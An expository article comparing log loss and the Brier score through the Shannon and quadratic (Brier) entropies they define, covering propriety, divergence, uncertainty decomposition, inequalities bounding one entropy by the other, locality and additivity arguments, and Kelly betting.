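# Shannon entropy and Brier entropy as measures of predictive uncertainty: log loss compared with the Brier score

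## The two losses and the entropies they define

A probability forecast gives an event a number between 0 and 1, such as a 0.8 chance of rain tomorrow. Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a single number. People use these scores to compare forecasters over many events, and engineers use them to train statistical models. Two especially common scoring rules are log loss, which machine-learning engineers also call cross-entropy, and the Brier score, or quadratic loss. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that, among public forecasting tournaments, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses log loss. Each rule also defines an entropy, a measure of uncertainty equal to the loss a forecaster should still expect after learning the true probability.

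Write q for the forecast, p for the true probability, and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not. Then, with natural logarithms:

- Log loss is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not.
- The Brier score is (q − y)².

Lower is better for both losses. Suppose the forecast for rain is 0.8. If it rains, the log loss is −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.223 and the Brier score is 0.2² = 0.04. If the day stays dry, the log loss is −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.609 and the Brier score is 0.8² = 0.64. If the forecast is exactly 1 and the day stays dry, the Brier score is 1, its maximum, and the log loss is infinite. Practitioners therefore often clip forecasts, moving them slightly away from 0 and 1, before computing log loss.

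### Why the honest forecast is the best one

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that existing scoring schemes tempted meteorologists to "hedge", that is, to forecast something other than what they thought would happen. He wanted his score, now called the Brier score, to remove this temptation. Statisticians call such a score proper, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected score.

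Some losses look sensible but are not proper. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of online teaching notes, gives the absolute loss |y − q| as an example. If a forecaster believes that rain has probability 0.8, saying 0.8 gives an expected absolute loss of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Exaggerating to 1 lowers the expected loss to 0.2.

For the Brier score, the expected loss of forecast q when the truth is p is

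p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right does not depend on q, and the second is zero only when q = p, so the score is strictly proper.

For log loss, the expected loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its slope as q varies is

(q − p) / (q(1 − q)).

The slope is negative below p and positive above it, so the minimum lies at q = p and nowhere else.

These arguments cover accuracy as well as honesty. If one forecaster knows p and another sincerely believes a different number, the first will have the lower average loss in the long run under either rule. The choice of rule can change which forecaster does best only when all of them are somewhat wrong.

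### Entropy and divergence

The Brier calculation above already splits the expected loss into two parts, and the same split exists for every proper loss:

expected loss = entropy of p + divergence of q from p.

The entropy is the expected loss of the perfect forecast q = p. The divergence is the extra expected loss from forecasting q instead. For the Brier score these are p(1 − p) and (p − q)². For log loss, setting q = p gives the entropy

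−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is Shannon entropy, and subtracting it from the expected loss leaves

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.8 when its true probability is 0.6. Under both losses, better forecasting can remove only the divergence from the expected loss. The expected Brier score is 0.28, of which 0.24 is entropy and 0.04 is divergence. The expected log loss is about 0.778, of which 0.673 is entropy and 0.105 is divergence.

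The (p − q)² form is symmetric, so forecasting 0.9 when the truth is 0.5 adds 0.16 to the expected loss, as does forecasting 0.5 when the truth is 0.9. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is asymmetric, and the same two errors add about 0.511 and 0.368 respectively. The order of its arguments therefore matters, and conventions differ. Waghmare and Ziegel put the forecast first. Below, the truth comes first, so D(p‖q) is always the extra expected loss from forecasting q when the truth is p.

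Claude Shannon introduced his entropy in 1948 for the engineering of communication systems, and the statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithm as a score for forecasts in 1952. Grünwald and Dawid (2004) explain how the two ideas are connected in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*. Suppose an engineer designs a binary code for the possible outcomes in which no codeword begins another. A codeword of length k corresponds to a forecast probability of 2 to the power −k for its outcome, so an outcome with forecast probability 1/4 gets a codeword of two binary digits. Log loss to base 2 is then the length of the codeword for the outcome that occurs, and Shannon entropy is a lower bound on the average length for any such code. A code can reach this bound if and only if all the probabilities are powers of one half.

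Brier's paper already contained the quadratic entropy, though not by that name. His example has ten rain forecasts, with rain on three of the occasions. He adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores are twice what they would be if he counted only the error for "rain". He worked out that a forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another should say 0.3 every time, for a score of 0.42. Saying 0.2 every time would score 0.44. In later vocabulary, 0.42 is the entropy 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, and the extra 0.02 is the divergence 2 × (0.3 − 0.2)². The ten actual forecasts scored 0.19, so they contained information about when it would rain.

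### From an entropy back to a loss

It is also possible to start with the entropy and recover the loss. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give a rigorous version of this result, which goes back to John McCarthy in 1956 and Leonard Savage in 1971. Take any concave function G on the interval from 0 to 1, meaning a curve that never dips below the straight line between two of its points. Then

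loss(q, y) = G(q) + G′(q)(y − q)

is a proper loss with G as its entropy, and it is strictly proper if G is strictly concave. (Their paper treats scores as rewards to maximize, so their G is convex and the signs are reversed.)

A plot of the curve G and its tangent at the forecast q illustrates the formula. The tangent's height at the right-hand edge is the loss if the event happens, and its height at the left-hand edge is the loss if it does not. When the event has probability p, the expected loss is the tangent's height at p. A concave curve never rises above its tangents, so the expected loss is at least G(p), and a forecast of p attains this minimum. The divergence is the vertical gap between the tangent and the curve at p.

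Substituting G(q) = q(1 − q), whose slope is 1 − 2q, into the formula gives the Brier score, which is (1 − q)² when y = 1 and q² when y = 0. Substituting Shannon entropy, whose slope is ln((1 − q)/q), gives log loss, which is −ln q when y = 1 and −ln(1 − q) when y = 0.

Conversely, every proper loss has a concave entropy. For any fixed forecast, the expected loss is a straight line as p varies. The entropy is the lowest expected loss at each p, and the minimum of a family of straight lines is always concave. Apart from technical conditions about infinite values, choosing a proper loss is therefore equivalent to choosing a concave entropy.

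Infinitely many concave functions can serve as the entropy. The function min(p, 1 − p) is concave but piecewise linear, and it produces misclassification error, which is 1 when the forecast is on the wrong side of 0.5 and 0 when it is on the right side. This loss is proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts of 0.6 and 0.9 receive the same loss. Log loss and the Brier score have strictly concave entropies, so both are strictly proper.

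### Scales, units and many classes

Much of the confusion in this literature is about factors of two. The quadratic entropy appears in three sizes and Shannon entropy in two:

| Entropy | Formula for two outcomes | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, from (q − y)² | p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Brier, summed over both outcomes | 2p(1 − p) | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Scaled Brier | 4p(1 − p) | 1 | 0.64 |
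| Shannon, in nats | −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Shannon, in bits | the same with base-2 logarithms | 1 | 0.722 |

Brier's own paper uses the summed version, which runs from 0 to 2. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) uses "Brier entropy" for 2p(1 − p) in one place and for 4p(1 − p) in others, with a footnote about the extra factor. The versions are easy to mix up. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, an introduction for general readers, MacKay (2025) puts the score to beat at 0.5 (ignoring his minus signs) in a town where it rains on half of all days, and at 0.09 in a town where it rains on one day in ten. The second figure is p(1 − p), and on that scale the first should be 0.25.

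Multiplying a loss by a positive constant doesn't change the best forecast or the ranking of forecasters, but it does change how the two entropies compare. A fair comparison therefore uses Shannon entropy in bits and the rescaled Brier entropy 4p(1 − p), which both peak at 1 and have similar curves. Bits and nats also differ only by a constant factor, with one bit equal to ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats.

With more than two classes, the forecast is a list of probabilities that add up to 1. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the class that occurred. The Brier score is the sum, over all classes, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others. With p and q now standing for whole lists, the entropies and divergences become:

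- for log loss, −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ and Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/qⱼ);
- for the Brier score, 1 − Σ pⱼ² and Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ)².

The expression 1 − Σ pⱼ² is also called Gini impurity. With two classes it equals 2p(1 − p), the source of the middle version in the table. With m equally likely classes, Shannon entropy is ln m, which grows without bound as m increases, while Gini impurity is 1 − 1/m, which stays below 1.

A further difference appears only with three or more classes. In an example from MacKay, two people forecast whether a football team will win, draw or lose. The first gives these results probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the second gives 55%, 45% and 0%. The team wins. The second person has the lower log loss because they gave the win a higher probability. The first has a slightly lower Brier score (0.38 against 0.405 on the summed scale), because that score also depends on how the remaining probability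 was spread over the results that did not occur.

### Calibration and the two kinds of uncertainty

A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. For example, it should snow on 90% of the days given a 90% chance of snow. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts and found that the forecaster needed to adjust his probabilities, because it rained only about half the time when he gave a probability of 0.8 or more. Brier also saw that calibration is not enough to make forecasts useful. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated but provides no information about any particular day.

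A forecast can also be calibrated whatever the source of its uncertainty. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts from an X-ray scan whether a doctor would say the bone needs a cast. The true probability for a scan is the share of all doctors who would say yes. Suppose the model predicts 50% for a large group of scans. The forecast is perfectly calibrated if either doctors would divide evenly over every scan, or half the scans clearly show a need for a cast, the other half clearly don't, and the model cannot distinguish the two kinds.

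The uncertainty about the ambiguous scans is aleatoric, because it would remain even if the model predicted the true probability for each scan. The uncertainty about the clear-cut scans is epistemic, because it concerns what the true probability is, and a better model could remove it. More work on the model would therefore help only with the clear-cut scans.

Any concave entropy G puts numbers on the distinction. Let p vary from scan to scan within the group, and let p̄ be its mean. Then

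G(p̄) = mean of G(p) + mean of D(p‖p̄).

The left side is the total uncertainty in the forecast p̄. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, and the second is the epistemic part. The equation follows from averaging the earlier split over the group. Forecasting p̄ for a scan with true probability p has expected loss G(p) + D(p‖p̄). The average of this loss over the group is the expected loss of forecasting p̄ for an event with overall probability p̄, which is G(p̄).

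For log loss, the epistemic part is the mutual information between the label and p. For the Brier score, it is the variance of p across the group, so the equation becomes p̄(1 − p̄) = mean of p(1 − p) + variance of p.

In both versions of the X-ray example, total uncertainty is 1, whether measured in bits of Shannon entropy or on the scaled Brier curve. By either measure, it is all aleatoric for the ambiguous scans and all epistemic for the clear-cut ones. The two entropies split the total differently in mixed cases. If half the scans have a true probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1, the total is 0.47 aleatoric and 0.53 epistemic under Shannon entropy, but 0.36 aleatoric and 0.64 epistemic under scaled Brier entropy.

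The equation holds arithmetically for any collection of probabilities, including several models' differing predictions for a single scan, and researchers often compute the split from such predictions. Ahdritz and colleagues stress that the result describes the actual scans only if the spread of predicted probabilities matches the spread of true ones, and that ordinary data with one label per scan cannot confirm this match. The ambiguous group and the clear-cut group both produce half "cast" and half "no cast", so telling them apart requires several independent readings of the same scan.

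## How the two binary curves compare

Shannon entropy in bits and the scaled Brier entropy 4p(1 − p) both form symmetric arches, so under either measure an event with probability 0.9 has the same entropy as one with probability 0.1. The curves meet only at probabilities 0, 0.5 and 1, and Shannon entropy is higher everywhere else.

| p | Shannon entropy (bits) | Scaled Brier entropy | Difference | Ratio |
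|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.722 | 0.640 | 0.082 | 1.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.469 | 0.360 | 0.109 | 1.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.0808 | 0.0396 | 0.0412 | 2.04 |
| 0.001 | 0.01141 | 0.00400 | 0.00741 | 2.85 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000214 | 0.0000040 | 0.0000174 | 5.34 |

Ahdritz and colleagues say that the two curves differ by no more than 0.15 at any point. This is correct, but the true maximum is smaller. The gap is widest where the two slopes are equal, which means solving

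log₂((1 − p)/p) = 4(1 − 2p).

The solutions are p = 0.5, where the gap is zero, and p ≈ 0.096 and 0.904, where it is about 0.109. Between these two peaks, the gap shrinks toward the middle and is at most about 0.011 from p = 0.4 to 0.6.

### Rare events

Below p ≈ 0.096, the last two columns of the table move in opposite directions as events become rarer. The difference shrinks toward zero, because both curves end at zero, but the ratio keeps growing. At a probability of one in a million, the two entropies differ by less than 0.00002, but the Shannon entropy is more than five times the Brier entropy.

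The ratio of Shannon entropy to the scaled Brier curve grows without bound as p approaches 0, because both curves start at zero but only Shannon entropy has an infinite slope there. Its slope is log₂((1 − p)/p), which is about 6.6 at p = 0.01, 10 at p = 0.001 and 20 at one in a million. The slope of the scaled Brier curve is 4(1 − 2p), which is never steeper than 4. The scaled Brier curve is the steeper of the two between p ≈ 0.096 and 0.5, and the two curves meet at 0.5.

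Each entropy is an expected loss, so comparing the losses gives a more concrete explanation. For an event forecast at its true probability of one in a million, the log loss is 19.9 bits if the event happens, while the Brier score, multiplied by 4 to match the scaled curve, is just under 4. Multiplied by p, these losses contribute 19.9 millionths to Shannon entropy and about 4 millionths to Brier entropy. The far more common case, in which the event doesn't happen, adds about 1.4 millionths to Shannon entropy and almost nothing to Brier entropy, for totals of about 21.4 and 4 millionths.

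The same reasoning gives a good approximation to the ratio for small p:

Shannon / scaled Brier ≈ (log₂(1/p) + 1.44) / 4.

Making an event ten times rarer adds only about 0.83 to the ratio, so the ratio grows slowly and reaches 10 only at a probability of about one in 400 billion. For the rare events that people actually forecast, ratios of two to five are more typical.

These factors matter when adding up uncertainty over many cases. It takes about 47,000 independent one-in-a-million risks to match the uncertainty of one fair coin toss under Shannon entropy, and 250,000 under Brier entropy. For risks of 1%, the numbers are about 12 and 25.

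### Bounding one curve by the other

Shannon entropy lies between two powers of the scaled Brier entropy. Topsøe (2001), in *Bounds for Entropy and Divergence for Distributions over a Two-Element Set*, proved a result that reads as follows in bits, with H for Shannon entropy:

4p(1 − p) ≤ H ≤ (4p(1 − p))^(1/ln 4).

The exponent on the right is about 0.721. Because 4p(1 − p) is at most 1, raising it to a power below 1 makes it larger.

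A short proof of the left-hand inequality appears in *Round elimination in exact communication complexity* (2018). Let s = (1 − 2p)², which is 0 at p = 0.5 and 1 at the two ends. The scaled Brier entropy is exactly 1 − s. Expanding Shannon entropy around p = 0.5 gives

H = 1 − (1/(2 ln 2)) × (s + s²/6 + s³/15 + s⁴/28 + …).

The coefficients in the second bracket add up to 2 ln 2. Since s is at most 1, no power of s exceeds s, so the bracket is at most (2 ln 2)s. Shannon entropy is therefore at least 1 − s. The two are equal only when s is 0 or 1, which happens at p = 0, 0.5 and 1.

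The series also shows where the two curves differ. Both fall from 1 in the middle to 0 at either end. For the scaled Brier curve, the whole drop comes from the first power of s. For Shannon entropy, about 72% comes from the first power and the other 28% from higher powers, which stay small until s is close to 1. Shannon entropy therefore stays high for longer and then drops steeply near the ends.

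The 72% is also the exponent in the upper bound, since 1/(2 ln 2) and 1/ln 4 are the same number. Close to p = 0.5, Shannon entropy is about 1 − 0.721s, while (1 − s) raised to a power α is about 1 − αs. Any α above 0.721 would put the power curve below Shannon entropy there, so Topsøe's exponent is the largest possible. Proving that this exponent works everywhere is harder, because the series for the gap between the two sides contains positive and negative terms. Topsøe showed that the gap is zero at the middle and at the end, first rises above zero, and changes the direction of its bend only once in between, so it cannot fall below zero.

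At p = 0.1, the bounds are 0.360 and 0.479, and the true value is 0.469. The upper bound is a good approximation at moderate probabilities, but at p = one in a million it is about six times the true value.

In *Why (4x(1−x))^(3/4) approximates the binary entropy so well*, van de Graaf (2026) studied the exact exponent that turns scaled Brier entropy into Shannon entropy at each p. It is 0.721 at p = 0.5, 0.741 at 0.1, 0.779 at 0.01, 0.865 at one in a million and 0.911 at one in a trillion, and it approaches 1 as p approaches 0 or 1. Van de Graaf proved Topsøe's conjecture that this exponent is a convex function of p. Because the exponent changes so slowly, a fixed value of 3/4 works well over most of the range, and (4p(1 − p))^(3/4) is within about 0.008 of Shannon entropy at every p.

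That error of 0.008 is absolute, and the approximation has the same weakness for rare events as the original comparison. At a probability of one in a million, it is about four times too high. No fixed power of 4p(1 − p) avoids this, because as p approaches 0, the ratio of the power curve to Shannon entropy grows without limit if the exponent is below 1 and shrinks to 0 otherwise. An approximation that stays in proportion for rare events needs a logarithm. Topsøe's paper uses the product ln p × ln(1 − p), which is never more than Shannon entropy in nats and never less than about 69% of it. At one in a million, it is only 7% too low.

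### Curvature

The curvature of an entropy curve, meaning how fast its slope changes, determines the cost of a slightly wrong forecast. As MacKay explains, the extra expected loss from a small error is approximately

½ × curvature × (p − q)².

MacKay calls the curvature the "penalty" of a score. For log loss in nats it is 1/(p(1 − p)), and for the Brier score it is 2 at every p. (Strictly, both curves bend downward, so these are the sizes of negative numbers.)

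Suppose a forecaster is wrong by a tenth of a percentage point. At a true probability of 0.5, a forecast of 0.501 adds about 0.000002 nats to the expected log loss. At a true probability of 0.01, a forecast of 0.011 adds about 0.000047 nats, roughly 24 times as much. Each error adds exactly 0.000001 to the expected Brier score.

In these natural units, Shannon entropy has the larger curvature at every probability, since 1/(p(1 − p)) is never less than 4, but this changes when both entropies are scaled to peak at 1. The curvatures are then 1/(p(1 − p) ln 2) for Shannon entropy and 8 for Brier entropy. They are equal where p(1 − p) = 1/(8 ln 2) ≈ 0.18, at p ≈ 0.24 and p ≈ 0.76. Between these two probabilities the scaled Brier entropy is more sharply curved (8 against 5.8 at p = 0.5), while outside them Shannon entropy is, with a curvature of 16 at p = 0.1 and about 146 at p = 0.01.

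Relative to the loss from a fair coin, log loss penalizes small errors more heavily for very unlikely or very likely events, and the Brier score penalizes them more heavily for events near even odds, so neither loss is stricter overall. The same curvature can also be read as a weight on different kinds of decision, as discussed in a later section.

Near p = 0.5, the two entropies carry almost the same information despite their different curvatures. *Semi-Supervised Mixture Models under the Concept of Missing at Radom* (2026) approximates Shannon entropy in nats by ln 2 − δ²/2, where δ = |2p − 1| is the gap between the two class probabilities. The scaled Brier entropy is exactly 1 − δ², so where the approximation holds, each entropy is a linear function of the other. The approximation is less accurate farther from p = 0.5. It gives 0.613 nats at p = 0.7, where the exact value is 0.611, but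 0.373 against 0.325 at p = 0.9, and 0.193 against zero at p = 1.

### Single predictions always come in the same order

Despite these differences in shape, the two entropies always rank yes-or-no predictions in the same order of uncertainty. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *Why Semantic Entropy Fails*, a paper about training language models. The slope of each entropy is positive between p = 0 and p = 0.5, so both rise over that range, and by symmetry both fall from 0.5 to 1. Each entropy therefore depends only on the smaller of p and 1 − p and increases with it. For example, a prediction of 0.93 is less uncertain than one of 0.2 by either measure, because 0.07 is smaller than 0.2.

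Any procedure that uses only the ranking of predictions by uncertainty will therefore give the same result with both entropies. In active learning, for example, a program picks the unlabeled examples that seem most worth labeling, often those with the most uncertain predictions. *Frugal Algorithm Selection* (2024) notes that three common ways of choosing them perform identically with two classes: the lowest probability for the favored class, the smallest margin between the class probabilities, and the highest Shannon entropy. Brier entropy would select the same examples.

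A cutoff on one entropy can also be converted to an equivalent cutoff on the other. For example, a hospital might send a scan to a second doctor whenever the Shannon entropy of the model's prediction is above 0.5 bits, which happens for predictions between about 0.11 and 0.89. A cutoff of about 0.39 on the scaled Brier entropy selects the same predictions. If the hospital switched to the scaled Brier entropy but kept the cutoff at 0.5, the range would narrow to about 0.15 to 0.85, and some scans would no longer get a second reading.

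The guarantee holds only for two classes. With three or more, the two entropies can rank individual predictions differently. A later section covers experiments where this could matter.

### Averages can come in a different order

The guarantee also fails for averages, even with two outcomes. Consider two pairs of cases:

| Pair | Mean Shannon entropy (bits) | Mean scaled Brier entropy |
|---|---|---|
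| One case at 0.5 and one at 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two cases at 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

The second pair is more uncertain on average under Shannon entropy but less uncertain under Brier entropy. The same reversal occurs whenever the two equal cases have a probability between about 0.110 and 0.146.

Shannon entropy is a concave function of Brier entropy. Plotted against scaled Brier entropy, it rises steeply at first and then flattens. Going from certainty to slight doubt therefore adds proportionally more Shannon entropy than Brier entropy, and going from serious doubt to even odds adds proportionally less. If two groups have the same mean Brier entropy, a group of identical cases will have a higher mean Shannon entropy than a group that mixes certain and uncertain cases. The two measures can therefore rank such groups in opposite orders only when the identical cases are more uncertain under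 Shannon entropy and less uncertain under Brier entropy.

The range of disagreement is wider for rare events. Suppose that in a group of 100 cases, 99 are certain and one is a fair coin toss. The group's total entropy is 1 on both scales. In a second group, each of the 100 cases has a 0.2% chance of going wrong. Its total is 2.08 bits of Shannon entropy but only 0.80 on the scaled Brier measure. The second group is therefore more uncertain than the first by Shannon entropy and less uncertain by Brier entropy.

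The split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is open to the same reversal, because the aleatoric part is an average of entropies. Return to the X-ray scans, and suppose a model predicts 50% for every scan in two groups:

- In the first group, a fifth of the scans have a true probability of 0 and the rest have 0.625.
- In the second group, half have 0.24 and half have 0.76.

The mean is 0.5 in both groups, so the predictions are calibrated and the total uncertainty is 1 by either measure. The aleatoric part under Shannon entropy is 0.764 for the first group and 0.795 for the second. Under scaled Brier entropy it is 0.750 and 0.730. The epistemic part is the rest of the total, so it is larger for the first group under Shannon entropy and for the second under Brier entropy. An engineer deciding which group would benefit more from a better model would therefore choose a different group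 depending on the measure. The margins are small, at 0.03 and 0.02, so an error in estimating the true probabilities could easily exceed them.

Ahdritz and colleagues recommend Brier entropy for most practical purposes because they think its simplicity largely outweighs "the minor differences". The differences are minor for a single prediction, where the two entropies are at most 0.109 apart on a scale from 0 to 1 and rank predictions in the same order. But their totals over many rare events differ by a factor of two or more. These calculations don't determine how much a rare event ought to count for a hospital or a forecasting tournament.

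## Theorems that favour one loss or the other

Some statisticians and philosophers have tried to settle the choice with axioms. They propose a property that any good loss should have and prove that only one proper loss has it. Such proofs exist for both log loss and the Brier score, so the disagreement is mostly about whether the properties are worth having.

### Locality

A loss is local if it depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Log loss is local, but the Brier score is not when there are three or more outcomes. In MacKay's football example, the first person gave a win 50%, the second gave it 55%, and the match ended in a win. The second person has the better log loss but the worse Brier score, because they put all of the remaining 45% on a draw. MacKay finds this "rather unfair", since neither the draw nor the defeat happened.

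In 1966 Emir Shuford, Arthur Albert and Edward Massengill proved that log loss is the only local proper loss for three or more outcomes, apart from constant multiples of it. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, gives a short version of the proof. Let f(q) be the loss when the outcome that occurred had forecast probability q. With three outcomes, the expected loss is

p₁f(q₁) + p₂f(q₂) + p₃f(1 − q₁ − q₂).

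For a proper loss this is lowest when the forecast equals the truth, so its slopes in q₁ and q₂ must both be zero there. It follows that

p₁f′(p₁) = p₂f′(p₂) = p₃f′(p₃).

This has to hold for every set of three probabilities, so x f′(x) must equal a constant, −c. The slope of f is therefore −c/x, and if a perfect forecast has zero loss, f(x) is −c ln x. The 1966 proof assumed that f has a well-defined slope. McCutcheon showed that the result holds without this assumption.

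With two outcomes, the same reasoning gives only p f′(p) = (1 − p) f′(1 − p). This ties the slope of f at 0.3 to its slope at 0.7 but not to its slope at 0.2, so many functions satisfy it. One of them is (1 − x)², the Brier score, for which both sides equal −2p(1 − p). The probability of the outcome that didn't occur is 1 minus the probability of the one that did, so locality adds no constraint and can't help anyone choose a loss for yes-or-no questions.

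McCutcheon defends locality, where it applies, with an example in which someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy gives probabilities of 0.7 to heads, 0.1 to tails and a six, and 0.2 to tails and no six. Beatrice gives 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, so they disagree only about the die. The coin lands heads and nobody rolls the die, yet Amy's Brier score is 0.14, worse than Beatrice's 0.135. Amy can fairly object that nothing has happened to count against her view of the die.

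The complaint is valid for a single round but weaker over many rounds. If Amy is right about the die, her average Brier score will approach 0.460 and Beatrice's 0.465, because the rounds with tails more than make up for those with heads. The non-local part of the score adds noise to the comparison but doesn't bias it.

Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, gives another reason to want locality. A statistician who uses Bayes' rule to weight several forecasters multiplies each one's weight by the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. The probabilities they gave to other outcomes don't affect the weights. With more than two outcomes, log loss is the only proper loss that agrees with this procedure.

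The philosopher James Joyce proposed an opposing condition in 1998. He argued that if two different forecasts are equally inaccurate, the forecast halfway between them should be more accurate than either. Beatrice's forecast is halfway between (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), so Joyce's condition requires the difference that Amy complains about. He reasoned that a random change to a belief, as likely to move it away from the truth as toward it, should count as harmful. McCutcheon accepts this for two outcomes but replies that shifting probability between two outcomes that did not occur doesn't move a belief toward or away from the truth. Joyce later treated the condition as optional.

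### Additivity

The probability that two events both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so a forecaster's total log loss is the same whether an analyst scores a series of events one at a time or as a single combined outcome. Shannon entropy therefore follows the chain rule, under which the entropy of two events together is the entropy of the first plus the average entropy of the second once the first is known. For independent events, the entropies add.

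The Brier entropy of a combined outcome is 1 − Σ pⱼ². If two events are independent, each joint probability is a product, and the sum of the squared joint probabilities is the product of the two separate sums. With G₁ and G₂ for the separate entropies, the combined entropy is

1 − (1 − G₁)(1 − G₂) = G₁ + G₂ − G₁G₂.

Two fair coins have a Shannon entropy of 1 bit each and 2 bits together. Their Brier entropy is 0.5 each and 0.75 together. Twenty coins have a joint Shannon entropy of 20 bits and a joint Brier entropy of 0.999999, and adding another twenty coins would barely change the Brier entropy.

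The shortfall can change which forecaster scores better. In an example from McCutcheon, one forecaster gives rain a probability of 1/2 in both New York and Tokyo, and another gives it 1/3 in New York and 4/5 in Tokyo. Both treat rain in the two cities as independent, and it rains in both.

| Method of scoring | Forecasts of 1/2 and 1/2 | Forecasts of 1/3 and 4/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score for each city, added | 0.500 | 0.484 |
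| Brier score on the four joint outcomes | 0.750 | 0.844 |
| Log loss, by either method (nats) | 1.386 | 1.322 |

An advocate of the Brier score can reply that nobody has to score joint outcomes. Forecasting tournaments usually score each question separately, and the average is then well defined. But someone still has to decide what counts as one question, and the answer isn't always obvious. A knockout tournament with 64 players has 63 matches and 2⁶³ (about nine quintillion) possible sets of results. Under log loss, a forecaster can give a probability for each match as it comes up, and the sum of the match losses is the loss for the whole tournament. Computing the Brier score for the whole tournament requires a probability for every possible set of results.

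A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. By the chain rule, the log losses on the tokens add up to the log loss on the whole text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token in nats, so a model that always spreads its probability evenly over 20 tokens has a perplexity of 20.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in November that developers use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) called it a good candidate for one such measure. He also quoted a commentator from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, who was unsure that it was the right measure for deciding how fast development should go. Because log loss is additive,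 two developers whose models split text differently can still compare total log loss on the same passage, whereas a total Brier score would depend on where the splits fall. This helps with comparing models, but it doesn't settle whether safety standards should track skill at predicting text.

### Betting

Log loss also has a meaning in money. Suppose a bookmaker offers fair odds based on probability r, paying 1/r dollars for each dollar on the outcome that occurs. A gambler divides an entire bankroll among the outcomes in proportion to their own forecast probabilities. If the outcome that occurs had probability q in the gambler's forecast, the bankroll is multiplied by q/r. The logarithm of this multiplier is

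ln q − ln r = bookmaker's log loss − gambler's log loss.

This strategy is called Kelly betting, after John Kelly of Bell Labs, who described it in 1956. When the gambler's forecast is correct, no other strategy gives a higher expected growth rate. That rate is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the bookmaker's forecast from the truth.

MacKay illustrates this with a biased coin at even odds. The gambler does best by staking a fraction 2p − 1 of the bankroll on heads each time, where p is the probability of heads. If p is 0.6, the stake is a fifth of the bankroll, and after 100 tosses with 60 heads the gambler has about 7.5 times the starting sum. A gambler who thinks p is 0.8 stakes three fifths each time and ends the same tosses with about 1/4,700 of the starting sum. Someone who believes the coin is fair doesn't bet and loses nothing. As MacKay warns, growth falls quickly when gamblers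 overestimate their advantage, and many gamblers stake only a set fraction of the Kelly amount.

Betting gives log loss a concrete interpretation, but only for people whose gains and losses compound, as the gambler's do. Grünwald and Dawid call log loss clearly appropriate for Kelly gambling and designing codes. They then develop a theory in which every other decision problem has its own loss and entropy.

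### Guarantees about other losses

A low excess log loss guarantees a low excess Brier score. For two outcomes, Pinsker's inequality states that, in nats,

D(p‖q) ≥ 2(p − q)².

The inequality holds because both sides are zero when q = p and, as q moves away from p, the left side rises at least as fast as the right. The left side has slope (q − p)/(q(1 − q)) and the right side has slope 4(q − p), and q(1 − q) is never more than 1/4. For example, a forecast with an excess log loss of 0.02 nats is within 0.1 of the true probability, so its excess Brier score is at most 0.01.

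A small excess Brier score does not guarantee a small excess log loss. If the true probability is 0.01 and the forecast shrinks toward zero, the excess Brier score never exceeds 0.0001, but the excess log loss grows without limit.

Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, extended the guarantee to a wide class of losses for two outcomes. The loss must be smooth, strictly proper, convex and zero for a perfect forecast, and it must meet a technical condition about behavior at 0 and 1. Convexity means that as the forecast moves away from the outcome in equal steps, each step adds at least as much loss as the one before. The excess of such a loss is at most a constant times the excess log loss, and the constant depends only on the curvature of the loss's entropy at p = 0.5.

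This follows from convexity. When the event doesn't happen, the slope of the loss is q × w(q), where w(q) is the curvature of the entropy. Because the loss is convex, this slope can't fall as q rises. Below 0.5, q × w(q) is therefore at most its value at 0.5, so w(q) can grow no faster than 1/q as q approaches zero. The same argument for when the event happens shows that w(q) can grow no faster than 1/(1 − q) as q approaches 1. For log loss, w(q) is 1/(q(1 − q)), which grows at the fastest permitted rate at both ends. The curvature for any other loss in the class can therefore exceed it by at most a constant factor.

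Painsky and Wornell conclude that log loss is a sensible choice for an engineer who doesn't know how users will judge the forecasts. However, as forecasts approach the truth, the excess log loss may shrink more slowly than the excess of another loss in the class.

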